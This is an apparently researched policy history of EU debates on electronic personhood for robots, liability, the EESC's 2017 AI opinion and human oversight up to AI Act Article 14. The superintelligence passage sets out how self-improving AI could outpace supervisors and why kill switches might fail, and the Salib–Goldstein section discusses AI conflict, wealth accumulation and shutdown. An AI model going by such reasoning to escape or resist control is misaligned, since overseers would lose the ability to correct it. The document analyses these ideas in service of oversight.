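The most damaging criticism came from outside the letter, in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They accepted much that Nevejans and the signatories disputed. In their view, legal personality is a fiction that a legislature can give to almost anything, and one legal person can have rights and duties that another lacks. A robot could therefore be a legal person, but they asked whether making it one would serve the people for whom the law exists.

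They saw two ways electronic personhood could harm people. The first is that people could use robots as shields against liability. Someone with a risky plan has a robot carry it out, so the robot owes the damages, but it has no money to pay the victim. Their main precedent was the International Tin Council, an organisation that governments had set up to manage the tin market. It ran up large debts and could not pay them when the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Its creditors sued the governments behind it, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. The governments later paid part of the debt in a settlement, though no court had ordered them to.

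In the second case, nobody is using the robot to avoid liability, because nobody directs it any more. Courts sometimes hold a company's owners liable for its debts when they have abused its separate legal status, but they can do this only if there are owners. A robot acting on its own would need someone to represent it in court and money to pay what it owed. Its creators could put money into an account at the start, but that money could later be taken out. Other sanctions that work on people, from an apology to prison, would have little effect on a machine. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concluded that an electronic person might become a "legal black hole" for human responsibilities.

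A New York case from 1966 shows how the first of these abuses could work. A taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. When one of the cabs seriously injured a pedestrian, New York's highest court refused to hold the owner personally liable merely because he had split up the business. An operator of delivery robots could do the same more cheaply if the law automatically treated each robot as a separate debtor.

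The other options in paragraph 59 affect how far this criticism applies to the resolution. An electronic person with compulsory insurance would start with some means of paying claims, unlike the Tin Council. But the Parliament set no minimum for the insurance or the fund, and the taxi companies had been insured too. It also listed limited liability for contributors to the fund as a separate option, which could shield manufacturers and owners whether or not the robot became a person. The critics would have done better to target that option. Gènéthique had come closer in February 2017, when it complained that the fund would free makers, owners and users from responsibility. It exaggerated, because contributors would still have been liable up to the limit.

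Bryson and her colleagues admitted that very careful planning might make robots answerable for their obligations. But they thought the risks were not worth taking because, in their view, robots had no moral claims to weigh against them. If robots came to have morally important interests, that part of the argument would need to be reconsidered, though the legal risks would remain.

### A status for some purposes only

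The most careful defenders of a new status wanted much less than full personhood. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo (2018) replied to Bryson and her colleagues that they had confused the question of whether the law should treat a robot as an agent in business with the question of whether it should be a person with constitutional rights. He rejected personhood for the foreseeable future because robots were not conscious and could not suffer, but he wanted lawmakers to seriously consider treating them as agents in business.

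His model was the slave in ancient Rome, who had no legal personality but could do business with a *peculium*, a sum of money or property that the head of the household set aside for him. Pagallo suggested registers of robots, insurance, and a digital peculium built into the machine. For self-driving cars, this peculium could serve the same purpose as the public funds that pay victims of road accidents. He compared Sophia with Alicia T, a program that the Finnish company Tieto made a voting member of a management team in 2016. He thought such a role might make sense without making the program a citizen. He also pointed to the opposite danger from the one Bryson feared, that current law may leave everyone unpunished when many people and programs contribute to a decision.

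The charge of confusion is not quite fair, because Bryson and her colleagues had said that personality comes in parts and that lawmakers should assess each right and duty separately. They would also recognise a weakness in the peculium, which is that it shielded the master. Under Roman law, he was liable for his slave's business debts only up to the value of the peculium, unless he had authorised the deal or profited from it. This limit is tolerable in a contract, where a merchant can ask how much money stands behind the slave before dealing with him, but a pedestrian has no chance to check before a vehicle hits her. For injuries, Roman law made the master either pay for the harm or hand over the slave. Pagallo's proposal is most convincing for contracts, and he made it conditional on first testing any new form of liability in special zones like the one Japan had opened for robots in Tsukuba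 in 2011.

German law offers a similar idea, partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*). A company that its founders have not yet registered can sign leases and hire staff because it needs to, but it has no legal capacity beyond what it needs. As Oxford Law Blogs (2019) explained, this reverses the burden of argument. Someone who makes a robot a full person has to justify withholding any right, such as protection as a worker, whereas under partial capacity someone who wants to give it a right has to show that its function requires one. This answers Nevejans's examples of the farm robot's leave and the care robot's salary better than anything in the resolution. It does not settle whether robots need even the capacity to hold money and owe damages if insurance can cover the damage instead.

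Kurki argued that an AI whose interests do not matter for their own sake could still hold rights against others as the administrator of a project that people had defined, but only if it could use its legal status, for example to manage property or make contracts. A program that ran an investment fund for clients might meet this condition, but a robotic lawnmower would not, even if it moved around the garden independently.

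### The consultation of 2017

The Parliament also consulted the public during the legal debate. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) announced the consultation in February, shortly before the vote, partly to gather material for a study of what the lack of common EU rules would cost. The consultation had a general questionnaire and a specialised one for academics, public authorities and other professionals in the field. The specialised questionnaire, reproduced in the response from the digital rights group EDRi (2017), contained 15 questions about respondents' experience and preferences, followed by six sections on the policy options in the Legal Affairs Committee's draft report.

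*Public consultation on robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Evas, 2017), which presented the first results in July, explained that anyone could take part in any official language of the EU. The Parliament received 298 responses, from an EU population of about 500 million, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Europeans Express Positive Views on AI and Robotics*. The respondents were self-selected and probably had an unusual interest in robots, a professional stake in them, or both, so the percentages are weak evidence of what Europeans in general thought.

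The preliminary results showed strong support for regulation. Respondents supported a central EU regulator, and Mondaq's *Europeans Express Positive Views on AI and Robotics* reported that 96 per cent also wanted international regulation. Liability rules were among their top four reasons for acting at EU level, along with data protection, values and competitiveness. These answers do not show whether respondents supported electronic personhood, because people who feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility and people who thought robots should have their own fund would both want liability rules.

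### Personhood and the duty to supervise

The dispute also matters for control, because people supervise machines more carefully when they have to pay for accidents. Suppose a company can hire a supervisor for its warehouse robot for €10,000 a year. The supervisor reduces the annual chance of a €1 million accident from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which saves an average of €15,000 a year. If the company is liable for the full damage, the supervisor is worth the money. If an electronic person owes the damages and the company can lose no more than €500,000, the company's average saving falls to €7,500, which is less than the supervisor costs. An accident would still cause €1 million in damage, but the victims would bear part of the loss. The EESC rejected legal status for robots in May 2017 partly because of this kind of incentive.

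The harm in this example comes from the limit on liability. If the robot had to carry insurance for the full €1 million, the insurer would have reason to charge more for an unsupervised machine, and the company would hire the supervisor. A legislature could also require supervision and fine companies that neglected it. Making a robot a separate legal person therefore does not have to weaken the human duty to supervise. But when the robot has a known owner, it creates a risk that the law must then correct and adds little to what ordinary insurance already provides.

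Rights that protected the robot itself would threaten human control more directly. Today, an authority that wants to stop a dangerous robot gives the order to its owner. If the robot had a right not to be destroyed or modified, a court might first have to hear arguments on the robot's behalf. This possibility was a better reason for concern than the farm robot's holidays. The adopted clause implied no such right, but Nevejans had included one in her list of rights that might follow from personhood.

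Her view of control was stricter than the Parliament's in some respects. She wanted people always to be able to make a robot obey, unless the order would endanger others, in which case the robot could refuse. If an order was dangerous to the user, the robot would give a warning. She also suggested that the proposed robotics agency identify research that might threaten humanity, such as work on self-replicating robots, and place it under strict external control. Both measures would apply before any accident, regardless of who would have to pay for the damage.

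The balance changes when a machine has no owner or its owner cannot be identified. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares such software with a ship. Under maritime law, a creditor can bring a claim against the ship itself, and the authorities can arrest it in port, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies. Giving ownerless AI agents a similar status would give victims a defendant and regulators something to seize. But arrest works because a ship is valuable, has to come into port, and cannot be in two places at once. The owner also usually provides security to get it back. A program may have copies elsewhere and be worth nothing to a creditor, and an ownerless one has nobody to pay for its release. A court could more usefully seize the program's money or the computers it runs on, though the computers normally belong to somebody.

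*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a way to control such agents without making them persons. Every obligation attaches to an existing legal person, and an agent whose ownership is unclear cannot register. An agent that loses contact with its owner loses its authority when its credential expires or when it fails to report back in time. Banks, platforms and other services in the system then refuse to deal with it. A regulator could use this to stop an agent before it did damage, whereas a claim against an electronic person comes after the damage is done. The approach depends on most of the services an agent needs joining the system. The proposal leaves open whether the law should ever recognise a detached agent as a person.

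### Agents that make contracts

In 2017 the debate was mostly about robots that might cause physical damage. By 2026 much of the legal writing was about software agents, programs that carry out long tasks for a user on their own, including buying things and moving money. Such agents would use the law as well as have to obey it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a start-up whose agents design a product and research its market. One negotiates a licence for someone else's patents and signs a confidentiality agreement. Another buys data and sues for a refund when the seller does not deliver.

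This has weakened some of the old arguments. Bryson and her colleagues had found it unclear what it would mean for a robot to hold assets. A program that controls an account makes this easier to picture, although the account still legally belongs to whoever opened it. The open letter's criticism that the Parliament had exaggerated what machines could do was reasonable about the robots of 2018, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the question now. The resolution's requirement that a smart robot have a body is even harder to defend today.

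But the new agents do not by themselves make personhood necessary. In the example above, the start-up can be the party to the licence and the plaintiff in the claim for a refund. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) lists benefits of treating AI systems as legal persons, such as letting them own property, sign contracts and appear in court, but concedes that the law can deal with gaps in responsibility without this step. Nevejans had reached much the same conclusion nine years earlier. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarises the work of the policy lawyer Baeyaert, who recommends limited recognition in particular fields, with final liability staying with humans. The survey also states that the EU has withdrawn its electronic personhood proposal, but no such proposal existed.

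Creditors also need to know which electronic person owes them money, which is harder to establish for software than for robots. A delivery robot can carry a registration number on its side, but a program can run as a thousand identical copies, or change so much with an update that it is debatable whether it is still the same program. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warned Gizmodo in 2018 that mass production would complicate any rights for machines, using votes as his example. *Toward Web 4.0* raises the same difficulty with AI agents that vote in organisations run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. No current standard guarantees that each agent has only one identity, so an electronic person that owed more than it had could leave its debts behind and continue its business under another name.

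In the United States, Idaho passed a law in 2022 that prohibits granting AI personhood, and Utah did the same in 2024. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, argues by contrast that courts will have to consider what protection AI deserves as its abilities approach those of humans, and should not presume that it can have no legal status.

The most novel argument since the resolution is about safety. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* refers to work by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to argue that rights to property and contract could reduce the risk of conflict between people and very capable AI systems. An AI with goals of its own may gain little by cooperating if people can switch it off or take what it has at any time. Being able to trade and expect people to keep the bargain would give it something to lose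 from a conflict. Delvaux's draft contained both a warning about the loss of control and a proposal for electronic persons, but she never suggested that electronic personhood might help prevent that loss. The argument assumes that an AI's goals would make peaceful trade worth more to it than taking control. Granting these rights would also let the system accumulate wealth, the kind of resource-gathering that Bostrom had warned about.

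## The Economic and Social Committee's opinion of May 2017

The EESC rejected legal personality for robots on 31 May 2017, fifteen weeks after the Parliament's vote and almost a year before the open letter. Its opinion is about AI as a whole, including work, privacy, war and superintelligence, and treats robots as one use of AI. The Parliament's resolution was about robots and mentioned AI in places.

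### Origin and vote

On 22 September 2016, while members of the Parliament were still preparing amendments to Delvaux's draft, the EESC decided on its own initiative to write the opinion. The EESC's short notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) explains that the committee wanted a broad approach covering all the effects of AI on society, good and bad, at a time when developments were accelerating. The opinion adds that Europe had reached a crucial point for setting the conditions under which people develop and use AI. An advisory body also has more chance of influencing a Commission proposal before it is written.

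The rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group who had worked as a lawyer for more than 14 years before turning to AI, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist*. The EESC's section for the single market, production and consumption adopted her text on 4 May 2017. On the day of the plenary debate, Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) announced that members would express conflicting views, especially on legal personality for robots. But members adopted the opinion by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions (EESC, *Sztuczna inteligencja*, 2017, the Polish edition in the Official Journal). The paragraphs on legal personality match those in the section's Dutch text, the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), so the objectors did not get them changed.

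Muller named no experts she had consulted, and the opinion mentions no hearing. She cited a survey of EU law by the Parliament's STOA panel, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee on work, the campaign group Human Rights Watch on weapons, and Stephen Hawking on superintelligence. None of them was an AI researcher. The EESC promised to organise a wider debate afterwards, with industry, unions, consumers, schools, hospitals and academics. At one such event in May 2018, Muller shared the programme with speakers from Google and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EESC's *Workshop 6* (2018).

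### Narrow and general AI

The EESC noted that AI has no generally accepted definition and divided it roughly into narrow AI, which can perform specific tasks, and general AI, which could perform any intellectual task a human can. All the applications it listed, including virtual assistants, translation programs, self-driving cars and automated trading, were narrow. It attributed the recent progress in narrow AI to greater computing power, large amounts of data and machine learning, in which a program works out patterns from examples without a programmer writing the rules.

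Narrow and general AI differ in the range of tasks they can do, not in how well they do them. AlphaGo was narrow although it played Go better than any human, and a general AI might be no better than an average office worker at anything. Neither definition therefore covers superintelligence, which the EESC discussed without defining. In recital P, the Parliament described a level of ability, AI surpassing human intellectual capacity, but did not say whether it meant at one task or at all of them.

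### The areas of concern

The EESC counted 11 areas in which AI raises concerns for society, but its opinion discusses them under 12 headings because standards and infrastructure have their own heading. Aarhus University's *Catelijne Muller* therefore gives the number of areas as 12.

| Heading | Paragraphs | Main concern or request |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 3 | Prejudice in data and among a narrow group of developers |
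| Safety | 2 | Reliability, and behaviour in unfamiliar situations |
| Transparency | 4 | Decisions that nobody can explain |
| Privacy | 3 | Data from household products, influence on children |
| Standards and infrastructure | 2 | Ways to test AI, European facilities for developing it |
| Work | 8 | Lost and changed jobs, surveillance of workers |
| Education and skills | 2 | Skills for working with AI, and skills it will not replace |
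| Access and inequality | 4 | Control by five large companies, distribution of the gains |
| Law and regulation | 4 | Outdated EU law, liability for damage |
| Governance and democracy | 3 | Filter bubbles, manipulation of voters |
| Warfare | 2 | Autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, terrorism |
| Superintelligence | 2 | AI that people can no longer keep up with |

The EESC distinguished internal from external safety. A system is internally safe if its program works reliably and resists hackers. It is externally safe if it behaves safely in society, including in situations its makers did not foresee and after it has learned new things in use. For example, a self-driving car with reliable, secure software could still mistake a fallen tree for a shadow. The EESC wanted companies to deploy AI systems only if the systems met specific requirements for both kinds of safety. This condition would cover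 software without a body, which the Parliament had left out of its register and Charter.

The EESC was more candid about transparency than the Parliament, which had demanded that an explanation always be possible. The EESC acknowledged that neural networks are often black boxes that no one has a way to explain. It still asked for systems whose workings people can explain afterwards, and did not say whether companies should stop using the ones they could not explain. To get around the problem, it suggested deciding which decisions people may leave to AI and when a human has to intervene.

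The rapporteur belonged to the Workers' Group, and the opinion gave the most space to work. Following Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the EESC argued that older machines had mainly replaced physical labour, whereas AI could replace thinking, and in almost every sector at once. It thought AI would more often take over parts of jobs than whole jobs. The EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, cites forecasts of job losses over the next 20 years ranging from 5 to 100 per cent, which is too wide a range to plan with. The EESC feared that a growing group of flexible workers would be left with small, badly paid tasks. It wanted workers to help design systems that would assist them. It also favoured research into an AI tax and a basic income, three months after the Parliament had removed both subjects from its resolution.

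The Polish translation changed the meaning of a sentence about work. Muller wrote in Dutch that technology does not simply happen to us, meaning that governments, employers and unions can choose how to use it. The Polish edition instead states as fact that technology does not take control of us, which denies the danger that the EESC raised a few pages later.

The EESC also took up military AI, which the Parliament's working group had left out. In its conclusions, it supported the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the detailed text, it said more cautiously that such a ban deserved serious examination, and it wanted the United Nations talks on the subject to also cover cyberwarfare.

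### The passage on superintelligence

The EESC addressed superintelligence last, in two paragraphs. In the first, it asked what possibilities and risks the development of superintelligence would bring, and answered with Hawking's opinion. According to the EESC, Hawking believed that general AI would mean the end of humanity, because AI would then develop at a pace that people could not match.

Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as Live Science's *Stephen Hawking* reports. The EESC changed "could" to "will", and the Dutch and Polish versions also use the equivalent of "will", so this was not a translation error. The opinion therefore contains a more confident prediction of human extinction than Delvaux's recital I, although the EESC attributed it to Hawking and did not adopt it.

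The EESC considered the subject worth discussing, but it did not say how likely it thought this outcome was or when it might happen. It cited no survey of researchers and did not argue that Hawking was wrong.

Hawking's point about speed gives a reason, which Delvaux had left out, why cleverer machines might escape control. The EESC did not spell out the reasoning, but it is roughly that a general AI could do any intellectual work, including AI research. It could therefore improve itself or design a better successor, which would be better still at designing the next one. If each round took less time than the last, the people supervising the work would have less and less time to understand what they were dealing with. However, progress might slow down for lack of computing power or because experiments take time. The argument also lacks a premise about the machine's goals, as Delvaux's recital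 did.

The EESC reported that some experts therefore wanted a "kill switch" or "reset button" to deactivate or restart a system that had run out of control or become superintelligent. It did not name these experts or recommend the idea itself. A kill switch stops the machine, while a reset returns it to an earlier state so that people can keep using it. If the design caused the trouble, however, the same trouble may return after a reset. Hawking's argument suggests that both devices would be hard to use, because someone would have to recognise the danger in a system that was developing too fast for people to follow.

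In the second paragraph, the EESC recommended what it called a human-in-command approach, in which people keep control of machines at all times and decide whether, when and how to use AI. It then called the discussion of superintelligence important but said that it currently overshadowed the debate about AI already in use. In its conclusions, the EESC went further and said that superintelligence dominated the discussion.

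The EESC offered no evidence for its complaint that superintelligence dominated the debate. The complaint may have been fair about newspapers and conferences, but it did not fit the Parliament, which had cut Delvaux's warning and debated mostly other things. Nor does it fit the opinion itself, which gives superintelligence 2 of the 39 paragraphs under the twelve headings and gives work 8. Safety, education and warfare also get only 2 each, so the EESC did not single out superintelligence for neglect. But it asked for specific measures on those three subjects, while on superintelligence it offered only a principle that it also applied to ordinary workplace software.

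The closing chapter on monitoring is more useful. The EESC proposed that policymakers, companies, unions, academics and others jointly watch for what it called game-changers, including large job losses with no new work in prospect, system failures, and striking leaps in AI's abilities that might signal approaching general AI. The aim was to take the right measures in time. The proposal combines Delvaux's call for preparation with the close monitoring that Dzhambazki had wanted instead. It also fits Hawking's argument, because if people can no longer keep up once general AI exists, the warning has to come before then.

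The EESC did not say how anyone would recognise such a leap, or set a threshold at which somebody would have to act. Even AlphaGo's victory was a success at a single board game, and observers could reasonably have disagreed about whether it brought general AI any closer. Without a threshold, companies and regulators could go on arguing about a development's significance while the work continued.

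### A code, standards and an infrastructure

The EESC asked for a code of ethics that would keep AI systems compatible with human dignity, integrity, freedom, privacy, cultural and gender diversity and human rights throughout their operation. The Parliament had annexed its own code to the resolution, but the EESC did not draft one or say whether it should be binding. It is also unclear where the code would apply, because the opinion called for a uniform global code, while Muller spoke of a "pan-European" one in the press release. Europeans could agree on a European code sooner, but it would apply to a laboratory in California only if the laboratory wanted to sell its products in Europe.

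In a more practical proposal, the EESC called for a standardisation system for verifying, validating and controlling AI. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what people need it to do. A program that looks for tumours in scans would pass verification but fail validation if it followed its specification exactly and still missed many tumours in patients who differ from those in its training data.

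Muller compared the standards she wanted with those for food and household appliances. The comparison makes her ambition clear, since Europeans can buy a kettle without inspecting its wiring. But a laboratory can test one kettle and assume that others of the same model will behave like it for years, whereas a system that goes on learning may behave differently a year after its test, as the EESC had pointed out under safety. By asking for control as well as verification, the committee implied that someone should check systems repeatedly, but it did not say who or how often.

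The EESC wanted the standards to cover ethical values too, which are harder to test. An examiner can compare how often a lending program refuses women and men, but somebody must decide which differences are unfair before she can say whether the program passes, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

The European AI infrastructure would provide open-source environments for developing AI, with code that anyone could inspect and reuse, along with good training data and places to test systems in real conditions. The EESC argued that this was needed because Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft controlled most of the development, data and expertise, and AI was not accessible to everybody even though some of them gave away their tools. It also saw a commercial opportunity in selling "responsible European AI systems" with a European certificate and label, as the EESC (2019)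 put it in a later position paper.

The EESC wanted AI to be developed openly, but it also wanted to keep AI from people and regimes that would use it for terrorism. These aims conflict because such people and regimes could use open tools too. The EESC did not discuss this conflict. For the narrow systems of 2017, the benefits of openness probably outweighed the danger. That would be much less certain for the general AI the EESC had described, and it did not specify when openness should end.

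The EESC wanted the Commission to use Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, to fund studies of AI's social impact alongside the technology itself. It complained that the part of the programme on societal challenges received less money than the other two parts and was shrinking.

### The moral hazard argument

The EESC argued that electronic personhood would create moral hazard, in which someone can take a risk while others bear the losses. A robot's maker and operator have a reason to be careful if they may have to pay for accidents, and that reason weakens if the law makes the robot liable instead. The EESC wrote that legal personality would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law".

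Suppose a manufacturer is about to sell 10,000 delivery robots and can fit each with a better sensor for €40, or €400,000 in total. The sensors would prevent ten accidents, each causing €60,000 of damage. If the manufacturer is liable, it spends €400,000 to avoid paying €600,000. If the robots are liable, and the manufacturer has paid a fixed sum into their fund, it saves €400,000 by leaving out the sensors, and the fund pays for the accidents.

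The victims in this example receive full compensation, so the EESC's objection differs from the fear that robots would have no money, which Bryson and her colleagues emphasised. A large enough fund would solve that problem, but ten people would still have accidents that a €40 sensor could have prevented.

Risk-based contributions to the fund would reduce the problem, as risk-based insurance would for the unsupervised warehouse robots. Manufacturers have other reasons to take care, including product safety rules, the expense of recalls and their reputation. The EESC called the moral hazard unacceptable without considering any of these. In its conclusions it wrote that legal personality would undermine the preventive effect, but in its detailed text it wrote, more carefully, that the effect *can* disappear.

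The EESC wrongly dismissed the comparison with companies' limited liability, saying that a natural person is always ultimately liable for a company. Usually nobody is, which is the purpose of limited liability. The EESC could have argued instead that people connected with a company have something at stake, because shareholders can lose their investment and courts can sometimes hold directors personally liable. A robot's maker who had already been paid for it might have nothing to lose.

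The EESC also warned that people might abuse the new legal form, though it gave no example. It asked instead for a study of whether existing national and EU liability rules were adequate and, if not, what new rules were needed. It did not accept the Parliament's view that the existing rules would fail. But it also did not solve the case that troubled the Parliament, in which a robot learns something harmful after the sale and nobody was careless, because keeping the maker liable preserves an incentive only where the law makes the maker liable.

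The secretariat of COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, also objected to the same clause of the resolution. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported that the experts who wrote to the Commission in April 2018 were blunter, calling the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

### Reception

The EESC had hoped to encourage a balanced debate without doom scenarios. The London newspaper City A.M. reported the opinion under a headline that began *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society*, although the article was mostly about standards, jobs and human control. Research Professional News' *Research into social impact of AI called for* (2017) led with the request for research money.

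The European Commission responded in its April 2018 communication on AI. After mentioning the Parliament's recommendations on robotics, it noted that the EESC "has also issued an opinion on the topic", without taking a position in that sentence on the opinion's contents.

Muller thought the opinion had more influence than that. On 9 March 2018 three commissioners had announced an expert group on AI, and she said this fully incorporated the requests the EESC had made nine months earlier, according to EU Reporter. She also thought the Commission's strategy met the EESC's call for the EU to lead the world in setting a framework for AI. She had an obvious interest in saying so, and the Commission had other reasons to act. In October 2017 the European Council, where national leaders meet, had invited it to propose a European approach to AI. Muller later sat on the expert group, which gave her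 a more direct say in the Commission's work than the opinion had.

She also chaired the EESC's permanent study group on AI. In June 2018 she urged Europeans not to sit back while the United States and China competed, as Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (2018) reported. In *Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)*, its later opinion on the Commission's strategy, the EESC offered to help evaluate all EU legislation on liability and product safety. The EESC's January 2019 position paper repeats the case against legal personality, the call for human control and the plan for a European infrastructure, but does not discuss superintelligence.

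## What human-in-command requires

The EESC named its principle in 2017 but did not define it precisely. Under the principle, people keep control at all times and choose whether, when and how to use AI. It also includes the phrase "machines remain machines", which the EESC repeated in its January 2019 position paper. Muller, the rapporteur, explained in the EESC's press release on the opinion that she did not mean technical control alone. She said people should also decide which tasks they hand over, how transparent a system has to be, and whether they want a machine to provide care or make medical decisions.

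Muller was making two separate demands, that people be able to control a system and that they have a say in whether to adopt it. A city council can have full technical control over facial recognition cameras, with trained operators and a working off switch, even if residents had no say in installing them. A parliament can also vote freely for a system that nobody can later stop.

In *People need to stay in control with AI*, an interview with the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), Muller said that almost anything is technically possible, but people should always ask whether it has to be done. One of her examples was a municipality that uses a program to identify residents who may be cheating on their benefits. If a resident asks why the program chose him, the municipality is legally required to explain but cannot. The municipality has to decide whether to use such a program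 at all, so an off switch would not solve this problem.

"Machines remain machines" is the least clear part of the principle. It makes more sense as a rule about responsibility than as a statement of fact, which would require nothing of anyone. That reading fits the committee's rejection of legal personality, and Muller told Agence Europe in June 2018 that there would always be a natural person to pursue. She also suggested that humans should make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help, while machines could make other decisions if a human could explain the reasons for them. This is less strict than control "at all times", but many neural networks would fail the condition because, as the EESC had acknowledged, nobody could explain them.

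Which humans are in command also matters. A manager who introduces a program to assign warehouse tasks has decided whether, when and how to use it, but the workers who follow its instructions have not. The EESC therefore applied the principle to individual workers too, saying that they should keep enough autonomy and control in their jobs. In a later opinion, the EESC (2019) added that workers must learn how to stop machines in an emergency. The committee did not say who should prevail if managers want a system and workers do not.

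### One patient, three kinds of oversight

Engineers and lawyers usually speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* explains that a person in the loop may have to approve each decision before anyone acts on it, while a person on the loop monitors the system in real time as it acts by itself. Human-in-command is broader and covers how an organisation uses and evaluates the system over time.

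Suppose a hospital uses a program to rate how urgently emergency patients need a doctor, from 1 (immediately) to 5 (can wait). A 58-year-old woman arrives with an aching jaw and nausea. She is having a heart attack, but the program rates her 4 because she doesn't have the chest pain it has learned to associate with one.

| | In the loop | On the loop | In command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The triage nurse | The triage nurse | The hospital's management, ideally with doctors, nurses and patients |
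| When | Before each patient joins the queue | While the program runs the queue | Before the purchase, at regular reviews, and after serious errors |
| What they may do | Accept or change the rating | Move a patient up, or stop the program | Refuse the program, restrict it, choose how nurses supervise it, or withdraw it |
| The woman rated 4 | The nurse sees her before the rating takes effect | The nurse has to notice her among the patients already waiting | A later review may show that the program underrates patients like her |

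The first arrangement gives the woman the best chance, provided that the nurse looks at her and not only at the screen, but it takes up much of the time the program was meant to save. The second is faster, but the error is hard to spot because the low rating puts the woman among the patients who seem to need the least attention. Command comes too late to help her, but it could protect many others. If a review of six months of records shows that the program often gives a 4 to women with heart attacks, the hospital can stop using it for adults with certain symptoms or altogether.

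Human-in-command therefore includes choosing between the other two approaches. The people in command could require a nurse's approval at night but only monitoring during the day.

Even "in the loop" can mean very different things. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe the possibilities using computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. They treat the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can query. In the weakest arrangement, the human only monitors, and the program's output would be the same without her. In another, the program queries her once at the end, and her answer becomes the output. In the most demanding arrangement, the program can query her repeatedly, and each answer can change what it does next.

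A nurse who approves a rating is in the middle position, and the program determines which question she has to answer. If the screen shows the woman's age, temperature and blood pressure but not her aching jaw, the nurse has little chance to correct the rating of 4 and may sensibly approve it.

### From the 2019 guidelines to the AI Act

Muller was one of the 52 members of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The EGE had already proposed a related principle, meaningful human control. The European Commission's summary of the guidelines lists human agency and oversight first among seven requirements, and gives human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight. The EESC's general principle had become one of three options, so a company could put a nurse in the loop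 without ever asking whether the hospital should use the program.

The expert group also defined command differently from Muller. In its wording, as printed in *Human Agency and Oversight*, command means being able to oversee a system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it "in any particular situation", which can include deciding not to use it. The group kept Muller's concern with the wider effects on society but tied the decision on use to particular situations, whereas she had also asked whether people wanted machines to do certain work at all. The group dropped "machines remain machines" and control "at all times", and conceded that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It asked for more extensive testing and stricter governance where people could exercise less oversight.

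The Parliament thought voluntary guidelines were not enough. In October 2020, it used Article 225, as it had for robotics, to request a regulation on the ethics of AI. Unlike the 2017 resolution, the 2020 one came with a complete draft law. The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) lists "human-controlled" AI among the principles and records that the Parliament adopted the resolution by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions.

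The 2017 resolution called for human control "at all times", but by 2020 the wording was more precise. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which the Legal Affairs Committee sent to the plenary, states that high-risk systems should allow people to retrieve control "when needed". The draft law combined the two ideas, requiring full human oversight at any time and the ability to regain full control when necessary. This avoids the 2017 resolution's conflict between constant human control and machine autonomy.

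The committee also set a minimum that does not require understanding the system. However complex a technology is, its user should at least be able to shut it down safely, change or halt its operation, or return it to an earlier working state. In another paragraph, the European Parliament admitted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular result, although it had demanded such explanations in 2017. It also wrote that technologies should not "decide for" people. Taken literally, this would rule out any delegation, including the kind Muller accepted for low-risk decisions.

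The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes programs for triage in emergency care. Under the current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge of oversight must be able to

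- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

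The requirements vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The nurse would probably need to be able to change the woman's rating, but the Act does not specify whether she must approve every rating or may just monitor the queue.

Lawmakers also lowered one requirement during the negotiations. Griesel and Matschak (2025) analyse the Commission's original text in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. That text required the supervisor to "fully" understand the system's capabilities and limitations, whereas in the final version the supervisor need only understand the relevant ones "properly". The change was realistic, since not even the developers fully understand a large neural network, but it also means that a system may be legal even if its supervisor does not know why it works.

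Article 14 covers most of what the EESC meant by technical control, but only part of what Muller meant by command. It lets the nurse decline to use the program for one patient. Other parts of the Act deal with whether hospitals should use such programs at all. They ban some practices, allow others under conditions, and leave the rest to whoever buys the system. The Act's separate rules on general-purpose models do not include Article 14.

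The stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features shows how hard it is to prescribe good oversight. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for the police, border control, migration and asylum. If each checker wrongly confirms 30 out of 100 false matches, and their errors are independent, only 9 get past both. But if both tend to trust the machine, or find the same faces hard to tell apart, the number could be close to 30.

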